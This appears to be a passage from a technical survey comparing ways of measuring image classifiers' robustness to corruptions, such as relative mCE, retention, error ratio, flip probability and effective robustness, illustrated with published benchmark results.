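*RECAP* (2026) uses relative mCE as its main evidence of robustness. Its model classifies small greyscale images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The model feeds each image into a network with random, untrained connections, turns the network's response into a coarse pattern, and chooses the digit whose stored pattern matches best. It is trained only on clean digits and tested on MNIST test images altered by the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at five severities.

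| Model | Clean error (%) | Relative mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RECAP | 11.7 | 34.1 |
| Simple neural network (MLP) | 1.9 | 52.1 |
| Random network with a linear classifier (ESN-Ridge) | 6.3 | 55.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.9 | 99.9 |
| AlexNet, adapted to digits | 2.1 | 100.0 |

RECAP has the lowest relative mCE but also the highest clean error, more than six times that of the simple neural network. The paper acknowledges this trade-off and explains that coarse patterns discard information. It does not present RECAP as a replacement for well-trained networks on clean images.

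RECAP's relative mCE of 34.1% is well below what lost accuracy alone would explain. If the simple network answered at random on 11% of images, its clean error would rise to match RECAP's, but its relative mCE would fall only to about 46%. This gap suggests that RECAP's stored patterns resist some corruptions.

RECAP has the better relative mCE, but it labels fewer corrupted images correctly than the simple network on at least seven of the 15 corruptions. Its clean accuracy is 9.8 points lower, so it can be more accurate on a corruption only if its drop is more than 9.8 points smaller. On pixelation, RECAP's drop is 5% of AlexNet's and the simple network's is 6%. Even if AlexNet lost all of its 97.9% accuracy, these drops would differ by only a point or two, so RECAP must make more errors on pixelated digits. The same calculation shows that it also makes more errors on shot noise, elastic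 distortion and all four kinds of blur.

On the other eight corruptions, whether RECAP makes fewer errors depends on how far AlexNet's accuracy fell. On snow, for example, the two relative scores are 36% and 82%, so RECAP makes fewer errors if AlexNet lost more than about 21 points.

### Small and negative drops

Dividing by AlexNet's drop gives the most weight to the corruptions that affect AlexNet least. On ImageNet-C, AlexNet loses 13.0 points on brightness and 48.8 on impulse noise. A one-point drop on brightness therefore counts almost four times as much as one on impulse noise in relative mCE, compared with about 1.6 times as much in mCE. Brightness, JPEG and elastic distortion make up 37% of the weight in relative mCE, though they are a fifth of the corruptions. This is why elastic distortion and JPEG could account for ResNet-50's whole increase over AlexNet.

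The effect is stronger when the reference model is very accurate and loses little accuracy under corruption. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) built a different set of corrupted digits from the one in *RECAP*. Its 15 corruptions include shifted digits, stripes and outlines. They compared a standard network, Conv1, with three adversarially trained networks and two models of other designs. Their published mean accuracies include the clean images, so the average drops given below are calculated from their accuracies on each corruption.

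| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Average drop (points) | Relative mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 (standard) | 99.22 | 8.5 | 100.0 |
| Conv2, trained on projected gradient descent attacks | 98.40 | 19.6 | 449.1 |
| Conv3, trained on projected gradient descent attacks | 98.45 | 20.9 | 579.1 |
| Conv3, trained on attacks from a generative network | 98.93 | 19.0 | 497.2 |
| Capsule network | 99.39 | 23.2 | 530.8 |
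| ABS, a generative model | 98.99 | 17.6 | 233.9 |

Adversarial training hurts robustness here by every measure. It lowers clean accuracy by less than one point but raises average corruption error by 11 to 13 points, so absolute error and the accuracy drop increase by similar amounts. Relative mCE shows a much larger harm. Conv2's average drop is 2.3 times that of the standard network, while its relative mCE is 4.5 times as high.

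Most of this gap comes from brightness. The standard network loses 1.9 accuracy points on brightened digits, while Conv2 loses 53.8, or 28 times as many. Averaged over 15 corruptions, this ratio contributes 189 of the 449 points in Conv2's score. Mu and Gilmer note earlier evidence that adversarially trained MNIST networks split pixel values into dark and light at about the midpoint. This split works on clean digits, which are almost entirely black and white, but brightening can plausibly push the background across the midpoint.

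Large improvements on other corruptions barely change relative mCE. When the image shows only the outlines of a digit, the standard network loses 32.1 points of accuracy and Conv2 loses 18.6. Conv2's 13.5-point advantage lowers its relative mCE by less than 3 points, because the advantage is divided by the standard network's large drop.

Relative mCE and the average drop subtract the same clean errors, but the weights also cause them to rank some models in opposite orders. The capsule network has a larger average drop than the Conv3 network trained on projected gradient descent attacks, but a lower relative mCE. Conv3 trained on attacks from a generative network has a smaller average drop than Conv2, but a higher relative mCE.

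In the mango-leaf results, Xception's score on brightness is even more extreme than Conv2's average. Its relative score is 870%, while its absolute error is only 1.24 times that of ResNet-101, the reference network. Together, these scores imply that ResNet-101's error rises by about 5 points from its clean error of 31.9%, and Xception's by about 44 points from 2.1%. Xception does respond badly to brightness, but its relative score is high as much because ResNet-101's error changes so little.

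Relative scores can also be negative. In *RECAP*, JPEG compression gives the RECAP model a score of −15% and ESN-Ridge a score of −13%, because both make slightly fewer errors on compressed digits than on clean ones. *RECAP* suggests that compression may smooth away small variations and make the strokes easier to tell apart. A negative score correctly records an improvement as long as the reference model, AlexNet, loses accuracy under the same corruption. If AlexNet improved instead, the denominator would be negative, and any model that lost accuracy would get a negative score and appear better than one that lost none.

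Dividing the average drop by the reference model's average drop would avoid most of these problems, because one small denominator could no longer dominate the score. Conv2 would score 229% instead of 449%, and ResNet-50 would stay at about 105%. But this score always ranks models in the same order as the average drop in percentage points, which needs no reference model and is easier to interpret. Both versions still give an advantage to less accurate models, which have less accuracy to lose.

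## Ratios, odds and prediction flips

The accuracy drop compares clean and corruption accuracy by subtraction. Other measures divide one by the other, or follow individual images to see which answers change. If $a_{\text{clean}}$ is a model's clean accuracy and $a_c$ its corruption accuracy, both written as fractions, the two simplest ratios are:

$$\text{retention}=\frac{a_c}{a_{\text{clean}}}\qquad\qquad \text{error ratio}=\frac{1-a_c}{1-a_{\text{clean}}}$$

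Retention is the share of clean accuracy that a model keeps under corruption, so higher is better. It is common in object detection. *BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) uses one minus retention as part of a score for models that answer science questions about blurred, cropped or rotated images. The error ratio is the factor by which corruption multiplies a model's errors, so lower is better. It also works for models that predict a number, which have an average error but no accuracy.

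A further option is to compare odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. An accuracy of 90% means odds of 9, and 60% means odds of 1.5. The fall in log-odds is:

$$\ln\frac{a_{\text{clean}}}{1-a_{\text{clean}}}-\ln\frac{a_c}{1-a_c}=\ln\frac{\text{error ratio}}{\text{retention}}$$

Medical researchers often compare odds in this way, and trend lines fitted to the accuracies of many image models often use a log-odds scale.

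Conditional accuracy is a model's accuracy on corrupted images, counting only the images it labels correctly when clean. Computing it requires a record of the model's answer to each image. One component of Rehman and Shafique's score starts from the images that the model labels correctly when clean but incorrectly when altered.

### One example on every scale

Suppose corruption lowers model A's accuracy from 90% to 60% and model B's from 60% to 35%. The last column below applies A's change to B's starting accuracy of 60%.

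| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model | A's change, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption accuracy | 60% | 35% | A | – |
| Accuracy drop | 30 points | 25 points | B | 30% |
| Retention | 0.67 | 0.58 | A | 40% |
| Error ratio | 4 | 1.6 | B | Impossible |
| Fall in log-odds | 1.79 | 1.02 | B | 20% |
| Conditional accuracy | 56–67% | 0–58% | Unclear | – |

Each measure gives a different prediction of what A's corrupted accuracy would have been if A had started from B's clean accuracy. B's actual 35% is better than the 30% predicted by the drop and the 20% predicted by log-odds, but worse than the 40% predicted by retention. The error ratio predicts an impossible error of 160%. Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, notes the same problem in medicine, where multiplying a patient's risk by a fixed factor can give a probability above 100%.

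Clean and corrupted accuracy only set limits on conditional accuracy. Out of 100 images, model A gets 90 right when clean and 60 right when corrupted, so it gets between 50 and 60 right both times. Retention is the upper limit, and conditional accuracy equals it only if corruption never turns a wrong answer into a right one.

The measures also differ in how easily a less accurate model can score better. If corruption lowers the accuracy of both models, a model with lower clean accuracy but higher retention must also have a smaller drop, and one with a smaller drop must also have a lower error ratio. The error ratio can be especially high for very accurate models, even when the drop is small. A model that falls from 99% to 97% has an error ratio of 3, which is worse than B's 1.6.

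As with absolute error and the drop, reversals involving retention, the error ratio or log-odds occur only when one model is worse on both clean and corrupted images.

### Why arithmetic cannot choose the scale

Retention and the error ratio differ only in whether they count right or wrong answers. In 1958, Mindel Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, discussed the same problem for medical treatments, whose relative effect on deaths differs from their relative effect on survivors. The accuracy drop and the fall in log-odds avoid this problem, since counting errors instead of right answers only reverses their sign. This symmetry does not show that either measure correctly describes what corruption does to a model.

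Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021) showed in *Shall we count the living or the dead?* that how a treatment works determines which measure of its effect stays constant between groups of patients. The same reasoning applies to image models. Suppose fog hides the object in a third of images, regardless of which clean images a model can recognize. Every model then keeps two-thirds of its clean accuracy, so retention is constant. Suppose instead that a clear view corrects three-quarters of the mistakes each model makes in fog. Every model then makes four times as many errors in fog as on clean images, so the error ratio is constant. Both explanations fit A's fall from 90% to 60% exactly.

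Sheps preferred to count survivors when a treatment raises the risk of harm. Corruption raises the risk of error, so the same reasoning would favour retention. Huitfeldt and colleagues point out that this reasoning needs strong assumptions. For images, these would be that corruption never corrects a mistake, and that whether it spoils an image is unrelated to whether the model already gets that image wrong. The second assumption seems doubtful, because an object that is hard to recognize in a clear photograph is probably also easier for fog to hide.

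Comparing models with different clean accuracies can help in choosing a scale, but the results may not favor a single one. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) tested models that find objects in an image and draw boxes around them. They measured performance with average precision (AP), a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects and penalizes false detections. Their "relative performance under corruption" is retention with AP in place of accuracy. The results below are for COCO, a widely used detection dataset, with 15 corruptions at five severities.

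| Detector | Backbone | Clean AP | Corrupted AP | Drop | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 17.6 | 54.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 (64x4d) | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 56.6 |
| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 49.7 |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 20.7 | 20.5 | 50.2 |

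A detector's backbone extracts features from the image, and its head turns those features into boxes and labels. A stronger backbone leaves the drop at about 18 points and raises retention, so it improves robustness as measured by retention but not as measured by the drop. A more sophisticated head increases the drop and leaves retention at about 50%, so robustness gets worse by the first measure and stays the same by the second.

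Michaelis and colleagues concluded that robustness comes mainly from the backbone, because a head can't recover information that the backbone has lost. This argument for retention is plausible, but it depends on how detectors work rather than on the arithmetic.

*Discourse on measurement* (Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar limit in psychology. In its example, people's recall of a word list falls by 30 percentage points over time after weak learning and by 16 after strong learning. Recall falls faster after weak learning, but we can't conclude that memory strength does too, because nobody knows exactly how strength translates into recall. Similarly, B loses fewer points than A, but whether B is more robust depends on the scale.

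### High retention and low error ratios in poor models

Michaelis and colleagues also trained Faster R-CNN on images repainted with the textures of random paintings. On COCO, training only on repainted images gave the highest retention (65.6%, against 50.2% for ordinary training) but the lowest AP on corrupted images (14.1, against 18.2). Training on both kinds of image gave the highest corrupted AP, 20.4, with a retention of 58.9%. Their benchmark ranks detectors by corrupted AP and reports retention only as extra information, so the detector trained only on repainted images would rank last of the three despite its high retention.

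In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) borrow the name "relative performance under corruption" for an error ratio. Virtual sensing estimates a quantity that is hard to measure directly, such as heart rate, from other sensors' readings. Brandt and colleagues simulate ten kinds of sensor failure on nine datasets and divide a model's average error under failure by its clean error. A lower ratio is therefore better, unlike in the object detection measure of the same name, where higher is better.

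Of the nine models tested on the heart-rate data, ModernTCN has the lowest error under sensor failure, 5.3 beats per minute against 9.7 for the next best. It also has the worst error ratio, 2.19, because its clean error is only 2.4.

Adversarial training shows the opposite pattern. It raised another network's clean error on heart rate from 6.9 to 13.1 and its error under failure from 12.5 to 15.4. The error ratio improved from 1.82 to 1.18 even though both errors rose. Adversarial training improved this network's error ratio on all nine datasets but reduced its error under failure on only four.

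Brandt and colleagues compare several ways to normalize error. One divides each model's error under failure by the error of a trivial predictor that always outputs the training average, a score they liken to mCE. All models on a dataset share the same denominator, so the score ranks them in the same order as their error under failure. On heart rate, the score rises from 0.55 to 0.67 with adversarial training, as it should, because the estimates got worse.

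They also say the error ratio serves the same purpose as relative mCE, since both are meant to separate degradation from clean performance. However, dividing by the clean error can rank models differently from subtracting it. On the battery data, the error of CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, rises from 0.011 to about 0.04, while that of PatchTSMixer, a neural network, rises from 0.033 to about 0.09. CatBoost has the smaller increase, but PatchTSMixer has the lower error ratio (2.6 against 3.7).

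### Are adversarial and common robustness independent?

In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) used retention to test whether adversarial training helps with ordinary image damage. They trained ResNet-18 networks to sort ImageNet photographs into five broad classes (birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish), with 10,000 images in each. They gave one network standard training and four adversarial training, each with a different attack and a perturbation budget that varied at random between about 1/255 and 13/255.

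Laugros and colleagues built their own set of ten perturbations because they thought ImageNet-C contained too many kinds of noise and blur and lacked rotations, translations and obstructions. They included only one noise and one blur after finding that networks trained on one kind of noise or blur also resisted the others.

| Perturbation | Retention, standard | Retention, four adversarially trained networks |
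|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.91–0.96 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.91–0.94 |
| Interference patterns | 0.81 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Upside-down images | 0.78 | 0.78–0.79 |
| Obstruction | 0.95 | 0.93–0.95 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.91–0.92 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.86–0.88 |
| Translation | 0.89 | 0.81–0.83 |
| Colour | 0.72 | 0.61–0.69 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.73–0.78 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.84–0.85 |

The averages are nearly identical. Laugros and colleagues also found that a network trained on all ten perturbations resisted attacks no better than the standard one. They concluded that adversarial robustness and robustness to common perturbations are independent.

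Adversarial training greatly improved retention under noise and blur and reduced it under changes of contrast, brightness, colour and position. The individual scores therefore don't support independence, if that means adversarial training has no effect. The effects happen to cancel out in this mix of corruptions. If noise counted three times and blur four times, to match the number of noise and blur types in ImageNet-C, the average would be 0.83 for the standard network and 0.87 to 0.88 for the others.

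The tie also depends on using retention. The standard network's clean accuracy was 83%, but the paper gives no clean accuracy for the adversarially trained networks. Suppose the one trained with projected gradient descent lost 7.5 points of clean accuracy, as a network with a simpler form of adversarial training did in the group's next paper. Its average accuracy on altered images would then be about 64%, against 70% for the standard network. Its accuracy would fall by 11.1 points, against 12.5, and its error ratio would be 1.45, against 1.74. The standard network would do better on absolute accuracy, but worse on the accuracy drop, the error ratio and log-odds.

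The effects on some individual perturbations are more certain. If we assume the same loss of clean accuracy, the adversarially trained network would be better under Gaussian noise and worse under reduced contrast by all of these measures. The results therefore support the claim that adversarial training helps with some perturbations and hurts with others more strongly than the claim that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated.

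A year later, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020) warned in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* that retention does not show clean accuracy, since even a network that guesses at random has a retention of 1. They therefore made it a rule to compare retention only between networks with similar clean accuracy. Retention, the error ratio, log-odds and the accuracy drop all rank two networks with equal clean accuracy in the same order as their absolute accuracy on a given corruption.

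Few adversarially trained networks meet this condition. In the 2020 experiments, on 100 ImageNet classes, the standard ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 73.3%, while four forms of adversarial training gave 65.8% to 69.4%. The paper's main method, M-TLAT, also blends pairs of training images, which brings clean accuracy back to slightly above that of the standard network.

The paper doesn't define how similar two networks' clean accuracies must be for a comparison. It compares the standard network with TLAT, its most accurate adversarially trained network, although their clean accuracies are 3.9 points apart. Both have a retention of 0.78 on brightness, but the standard network's accuracy is 57% and TLAT's is 54%. On JPEG compression, TLAT's higher retention (0.97 against 0.80) outweighs its lower clean accuracy, and it reaches 67% accuracy against the standard network's 59%.

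### Counting only images the model gets right

A model that guesses at random gets a low conditional accuracy. With a thousand classes, it would correctly classify only one in a thousand corrupted images, even among those whose clean versions it happened to get right.

The share of a model's correct clean answers that survive corruption is hard to compare between models, because each model is tested on a different set of images. Suppose that, for any model, a correct answer survives corruption 70% of the time on easy images and 30% of the time on hard ones. A model that gets 60 easy and 30 hard images right when clean keeps 51 of its 90 correct answers, or 57%. A model that gets only the 60 easy images right keeps 70%. The weaker model scores higher although corruption affects both in the same way. Restricting the test to images that both models get right when clean would fix this, but it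 would discard the hard images that only the better model recognizes.

### Flip probability

Flip probability measures how often a model changes its answer, whether or not the answer is right. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced it with ImageNet-P, in which each photograph becomes a sequence of more than 30 slightly different frames. In one kind of sequence, for example, the image slides sideways by one pixel at a time. Over all the sequences, the flip probability is:

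$$\text{flip probability}=\frac{\text{pairs of neighbouring frames with different answers}}{\text{all pairs of neighbouring frames}}$$

When the scale of an image varies from frame to frame, ResNet-18's prediction changes between 15.6% of neighbouring frames. This percentage is its flip probability. Noisy frames have no natural order, so the prediction for each is compared with the prediction for the clean image instead. Dividing a model's flip probability by AlexNet's gives its flip rate, which Hendrycks and Dietterich average over ten perturbations.

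The formula does not use correct labels, so it also works on unlabelled images, such as footage from a camera in use. Hendrycks and Dietterich argue that erratic predictions undermine users' trust.

They reported a large gain in stability from adversarial logit pairing, a defence that trains a network to give similar outputs for an image and an adversarially altered copy of it. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained further with this method had a 41% lower mean flip probability. This is a relative decrease, so a flip probability of 10% would fall to 5.9%. Other researchers had already broken the method as a defence against attacks, so its benefit for ordinary perturbations was unexpected.

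Hendrycks and Dietterich did not report this network's clean accuracy, and Laugros and colleagues list adversarial logit pairing among methods that reduce clean accuracy. The result therefore shows that the network's predictions became steadier, but not that more of them were correct.

A program that labels every image "dog" has a flip probability of zero, and real networks can also be consistently wrong. AlexNet misclassifies 43.5% of clean images, but its answer changes between only 4.9% of pairs of neighbouring frames when brightness varies. If its error rate on these frames is about the same as on clean images, roughly nine in ten of its wrong answers must carry over unchanged to the next frame.

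Networks can also rank differently on stability than on accuracy on corrupted images. VGG-19 has a lower mean flip rate than ResNet-18 (66.9% against 72.8%) but a higher mCE (88.9% against 84.7%), so its predictions flip less often under slight changes but are wrong more often under heavier corruption.

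## Error measured against an accuracy trend line

Every measure so far assumes something about how much corruption accuracy a model should lose when its clean accuracy is lower. Effective robustness replaces that assumption with an estimate from ordinary models. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* after testing 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Models with higher clean accuracy usually also did better on altered or newly collected images, so Taori and colleagues wanted to credit a training method only with accuracy beyond what the model's clean accuracy would predict.

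### How effective robustness works

The calculation has five steps:

1. Gather standard models with a wide range of clean accuracies. Taori and colleagues used 78, from AlexNet to EfficientNet.
2. Plot each model as a point, with its clean accuracy on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the altered test set on the vertical axis.
3. Rescale both axes with the logit, which is the log-odds from the previous section.
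4. Fit a straight line to the rescaled points. Converted back to ordinary percentages, this line is the baseline curve.
5. Find the curve's value at the clean accuracy of the model under test, and subtract it from that model's actual accuracy on the altered images.

If $x$ is a clean accuracy, $\beta(x)$ the baseline curve, and $w$ and $b$ the slope and intercept of the fitted line, then:

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x)=w\,\operatorname{logit}(x)+b,\qquad \operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

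$$\text{effective robustness:}\quad \rho(f)=a_c(f)-\beta\big(a_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

A model on the curve has an effective robustness of zero, and one above it has a positive value in percentage points.

The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 60% accuracy raises the log-odds by 0.4, while going from 89% to 99% raises them by 2.5. A straight line fitted to untransformed accuracies would eventually predict values below 0% or above 100%, which a line on the logit scale can't do. The logit line also tends to fit better, but this has to be checked against the data for each test set.

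Taori and colleagues motivate effective robustness with two hypothetical models. One falls from 80% accuracy on clean images to 75% on altered images, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the altered images, but they call the first more robust because it loses 5 points instead of 14. Effective robustness gives the same ranking as this comparison of accuracy drops only if the baseline curve rises by more than one point between 80% and 90% clean accuracy, which is likely for any curve fitted to real models.

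A high effective robustness does not make a training method useful, since the method may have lowered accuracy on both clean and altered images. Taori and colleagues therefore added relative robustness, which compares a model $f'$ trained with the method to the same model $f$ without it:

$$\text{relative robustness:}\quad \tau(f')=a_c(f')-a_c(f)$$

Relative robustness is a difference in absolute accuracy and is unrelated to relative mCE, despite the similar name. Taori and colleagues ask for both relative and effective robustness to be positive. The model must be more accurate on the shifted data than the standard model it came from, by more than its change in clean accuracy would predict.

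### The simpler measures as assumed lines

Each of the simpler measures corresponds to a line on a plot of corruption accuracy against clean accuracy. The line passes through the point $(x_0, y_0)$, where $x_0$ is a standard model's clean accuracy and $y_0$ is its corruption accuracy. Another model counts as more robust under that measure exactly when it lies above the line.

The last column below applies this to two ResNet-50s from Taori and colleagues' appendix. The standard one has 76.1% clean accuracy and 41.6% corruption accuracy. The other was adversarially trained with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 and has 62.4% clean accuracy, so the column gives the corruption accuracy it would need to match the standard model.

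| Measure | Assumed line | Corruption accuracy expected at $x$ | At 62.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption accuracy | Flat | $y_0$ | 41.6% |
| Accuracy drop | Slope of one | $y_0-(x_0-x)$ | 27.9% |
| Retention | Through 0% on both axes | $y_0\,x/x_0$ | 34.1% |
| Error ratio | Through 100% on both axes | $1-(1-y_0)\frac{1-x}{1-x_0}$ | 8.0% |
| Fall in log-odds | Slope of one on the logit scale | $\operatorname{logit}y_0-(\operatorname{logit}x_0-\operatorname{logit}x)$, converted back | 27.1% |

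The adversarially trained network's actual corruption accuracy is 32.4%. It is more robust than the standard network when measured by accuracy drop, error ratio or log-odds, and less robust when measured by absolute accuracy or retention. The results differ only because each measure implies a different expected loss of corruption accuracy for a network with 13.7 points less clean accuracy, ranging from no loss to 34 points.

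Effective robustness also assumes a straight line on the logit scale, but it takes the line's slope and height from data. If the fitted slope is one, effective robustness and log-odds place a model on the same side of the line through a typical standard model.

### Finding a line for image corruptions

Taori and colleagues were mainly interested in natural changes, such as newly photographed objects, but they also tested their models on 38 corruption settings. These settings cover greyscale and the 19 ImageNet-C types, including the four extras. Most types were tested twice, once applied in memory and once read from the stored files. The appendix gives the average corruption accuracy of nearly every model, but effective robustness on corruptions for only three.

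Those three are enough to recover the baseline curve. All of them learned from distorted images:

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | Published effective robustness | Implied baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on four of the test corruptions | 72.7 | 51.8 | +13.3 | 38.5 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | +14.2 | 44.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 79.9 | 65.6 | +13.2 | 52.4 |

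On the logit scale, the three baseline values lie on a line with a slope of about 1.41 and an intercept of about −1.85:

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x)\approx 1.41\,\operatorname{logit}(x)-1.85$$

The appendix also lists corruption accuracies for about 80 standard models, which can be used to check the recovered curve. The curve's prediction errors average close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 3 points.

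Near ResNet-50's clean accuracy, one more point of clean accuracy goes with about 1.9 more points of corruption accuracy. Comparing models by accuracy drop implies a gain of one point, and comparing them by retention implies about half a point. The curve's slope is close to one around 60% clean accuracy, so the drop is a fair approximation there, but not at higher accuracies. Of the models in the previous section, model A, which fell from 90% to 60%, would be about 18 points below the curve, and model B, which fell from 60% to 35%, would be about 13 points above it.

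A scatter of 3 points is large compared with many reported improvements, and much of it is systematic. The VGG networks without batch normalization are all 4 to 6 points below the curve, while GoogLeNet, Inception v3, Inception v4 and Inception-ResNet v2 are 3 to 5 points above it. Two standard models, a ResNet-50 fine-tuned for the resolution of the test images and a ResNeXt-101, both have clean accuracies of about 79%, but their corruption accuracies are 43% and 52% respectively. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the baseline might depend on properties such as architecture, and it evidently does for corruptions.

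Hendrycks and Dietterich's older results show the same pattern. The table compares their other networks with a logit line drawn through AlexNet (21.1% average corruption accuracy) and ResNet-50 (39.0%).

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | Predicted by the line (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 58.2 | 17.9 | 22.2 | −4.3 |
| VGG-11 | 69.0 | 26.2 | 31.1 | −5.0 |
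| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 33.1 | 31.9 | +1.2 |
| VGG-19 | 72.4 | 29.7 | 34.6 | −4.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 74.2 | 35.5 | 36.7 | −1.2 |

A comparison between networks of different designs, such as VGG-11 and ResNet-18, could therefore show several points of "effective robustness" unrelated to their training.

Two models are also too few to determine the slope. The line through AlexNet and ResNet-50 has a slope of 0.97, well below the 1.41 fitted to Taori and colleagues' larger collection. Measured against the larger collection's curve, AlexNet has an effective robustness of +3 points and ResNet-50 has −3. Effective robustness therefore falls by 6 points from AlexNet to ResNet-50, whereas the reversal measured by the average drop is under 2 points.

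### Adversarially trained models above the line

Taori and colleagues' main results for adversarial training come from two tests made of video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. In both, clean accuracy is accuracy on one chosen frame from each video. The harder measure counts a model as correct only if it labels that frame and up to 20 similar neighbouring frames correctly. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and +4.9 on YTBB-Robust.

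The adversarially trained networks had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points on the first test and −0.7 on the second. These averages cover only variants of ResNet-50, whose effective robustness was somewhat lower, at +4.3 and +3.9 points. Adversarial training thus kept more predictions correct across frames than the networks' lower accuracy would suggest, but on the first test these networks still failed much more often than ordinarily trained ones. A test that counts the worst of many similar frames resembles an attack more closely than fog or blur does, so these results may not apply to corruptions.

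The recovered curve makes it possible to check this. In the table below, the first effective robustness column uses that curve, and the second uses a line through only ResNet-18 and ResNet-152 to reduce the influence of architecture. Both columns are rounded to whole points because the curves are approximate. The last row is the earlier example of a standard ResNet-50 that answers at random on one image in five.

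| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | Effective robustness, all standard models | Effective robustness, ResNets only | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 41.6 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| $\ell_\infty$, budget 4/255 | 62.4 | 32.4 | +8 | +6 | −9.2 |
| $\ell_\infty$, budget 8/255 | 47.9 | 23.9 | +12 | +9 | −17.7 |
| $\ell_2$, budget 3 | 57.9 | 31.8 | +12 | +9 | −9.8 |
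| "Free" adversarial training, a cheaper version | 60.5 | 29.4 | +7 | +5 | −12.2 |
| Standard, one random answer in five | 60.9 | 33.3 | +11 | +8 | −8.3 |

All four adversarially trained networks are above both lines, but they label far fewer corrupted images correctly than the standard network. The appendix lists six more adversarially trained ResNet-50s, which also had Gaussian noise added to their training images. Their effective robustness is higher, between about +9 and +20 points, and their relative robustness ranges from −1.0 to −11.8. Eight of the 38 corruption settings are kinds of noise, so part of these six networks' advantage probably comes from training on similar images. None of the ten networks meets the requirement that both effective and relative robustness be positive.

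The last row of the table shows a serious problem with effective robustness, which the accuracy drop shares. Mixing in random answers raises ResNet-50's effective robustness from −3 to +11 points, higher than that of the networks trained with "free" adversarial training or a budget of 4/255. Random answers reduce clean and corruption accuracy by the same proportion, so they move a network along a straight line towards 0% on both axes. Standard models lose corruption accuracy faster than this as their clean accuracy falls, so the baseline curve drops below that line.

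Relative robustness exposes this case, because the random answers lower corruption accuracy by 8.3 points. But it is also negative for adversarially trained networks, so it can't show whether they are really less sensitive to corruption. That depends on how they lose clean accuracy. If adversarial training makes a network resemble a smaller or less trained standard network, the baseline curve is the right comparison and the gains are real. If the lost accuracy is more like random mistakes, spread evenly over easy and hard images, retention is the better measure. By retention, only the $\ell_2$ network does better than the standard one, and only slightly (55.0% against 54.6%).

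Some models trained on adversarial images do pass both tests. AdvProp adds adversarial images to the clean training images instead of replacing them. Compared with an EfficientNet-B5 trained with the same data augmentation, an AdvProp version has slightly higher clean accuracy (84.3% against 83.6%) and much higher corruption accuracy (67.8% against 62.3%). Its relative robustness is +5.5 points, and its effective robustness on the recovered curve is about +5.

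Another exception is an adversarially trained network with added layers that remove noise from its internal features. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's objects, it has an effective robustness of +22.7 points and a relative robustness of +5.7 points. But results on one kind of change don't reliably predict results on others. Among nonstandard models, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set.

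Meeting both requirements is also difficult for other methods. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) used both measures to study models trained on few labelled images and found that interventions often failed to improve both at once.

### Which corruptions follow a line

An average over many corruptions can have a reasonable trend line even if some have none. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues examined each corruption separately, as part of a study with more than 3,000 trained models and about 100,000 evaluations. They used the probit scale, which is based on the normal distribution and gives very similar results to the logit, and measured fit with $R^2$, the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for.

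On CIFAR-10-C, they found clear linear trends, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.94, for eight corruptions: fog, brightness, snow, frost, defocus blur, elastic distortion, spatter and saturation. Spatter and saturation are extra types, so the list includes only six of the standard 15. Among the corruptions with a published figure, fog has the closest fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.990 over 790 models. Several other corruptions showed no linear trend. Gaussian noise had one of the worst fits, with an $R^2$ of 0.44 in a dedicated experiment.

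Miller and colleagues proposed a mathematical explanation. Suppose two classes of images are clouds of points centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction, and a classifier with weights $\theta$ decides by the sign of $\theta^{\top}x$. Its accuracy is:

$$a_{\text{clean}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^{\top}\mu}{\|\theta\|\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function that the probit scale undoes. If a corruption multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, it multiplies the probit of every classifier's accuracy by the same factor, $\alpha/\gamma$. All classifiers then lie on one line. Moving the clouds in a random direction as well disturbs the line only slightly when the images have many pixels.

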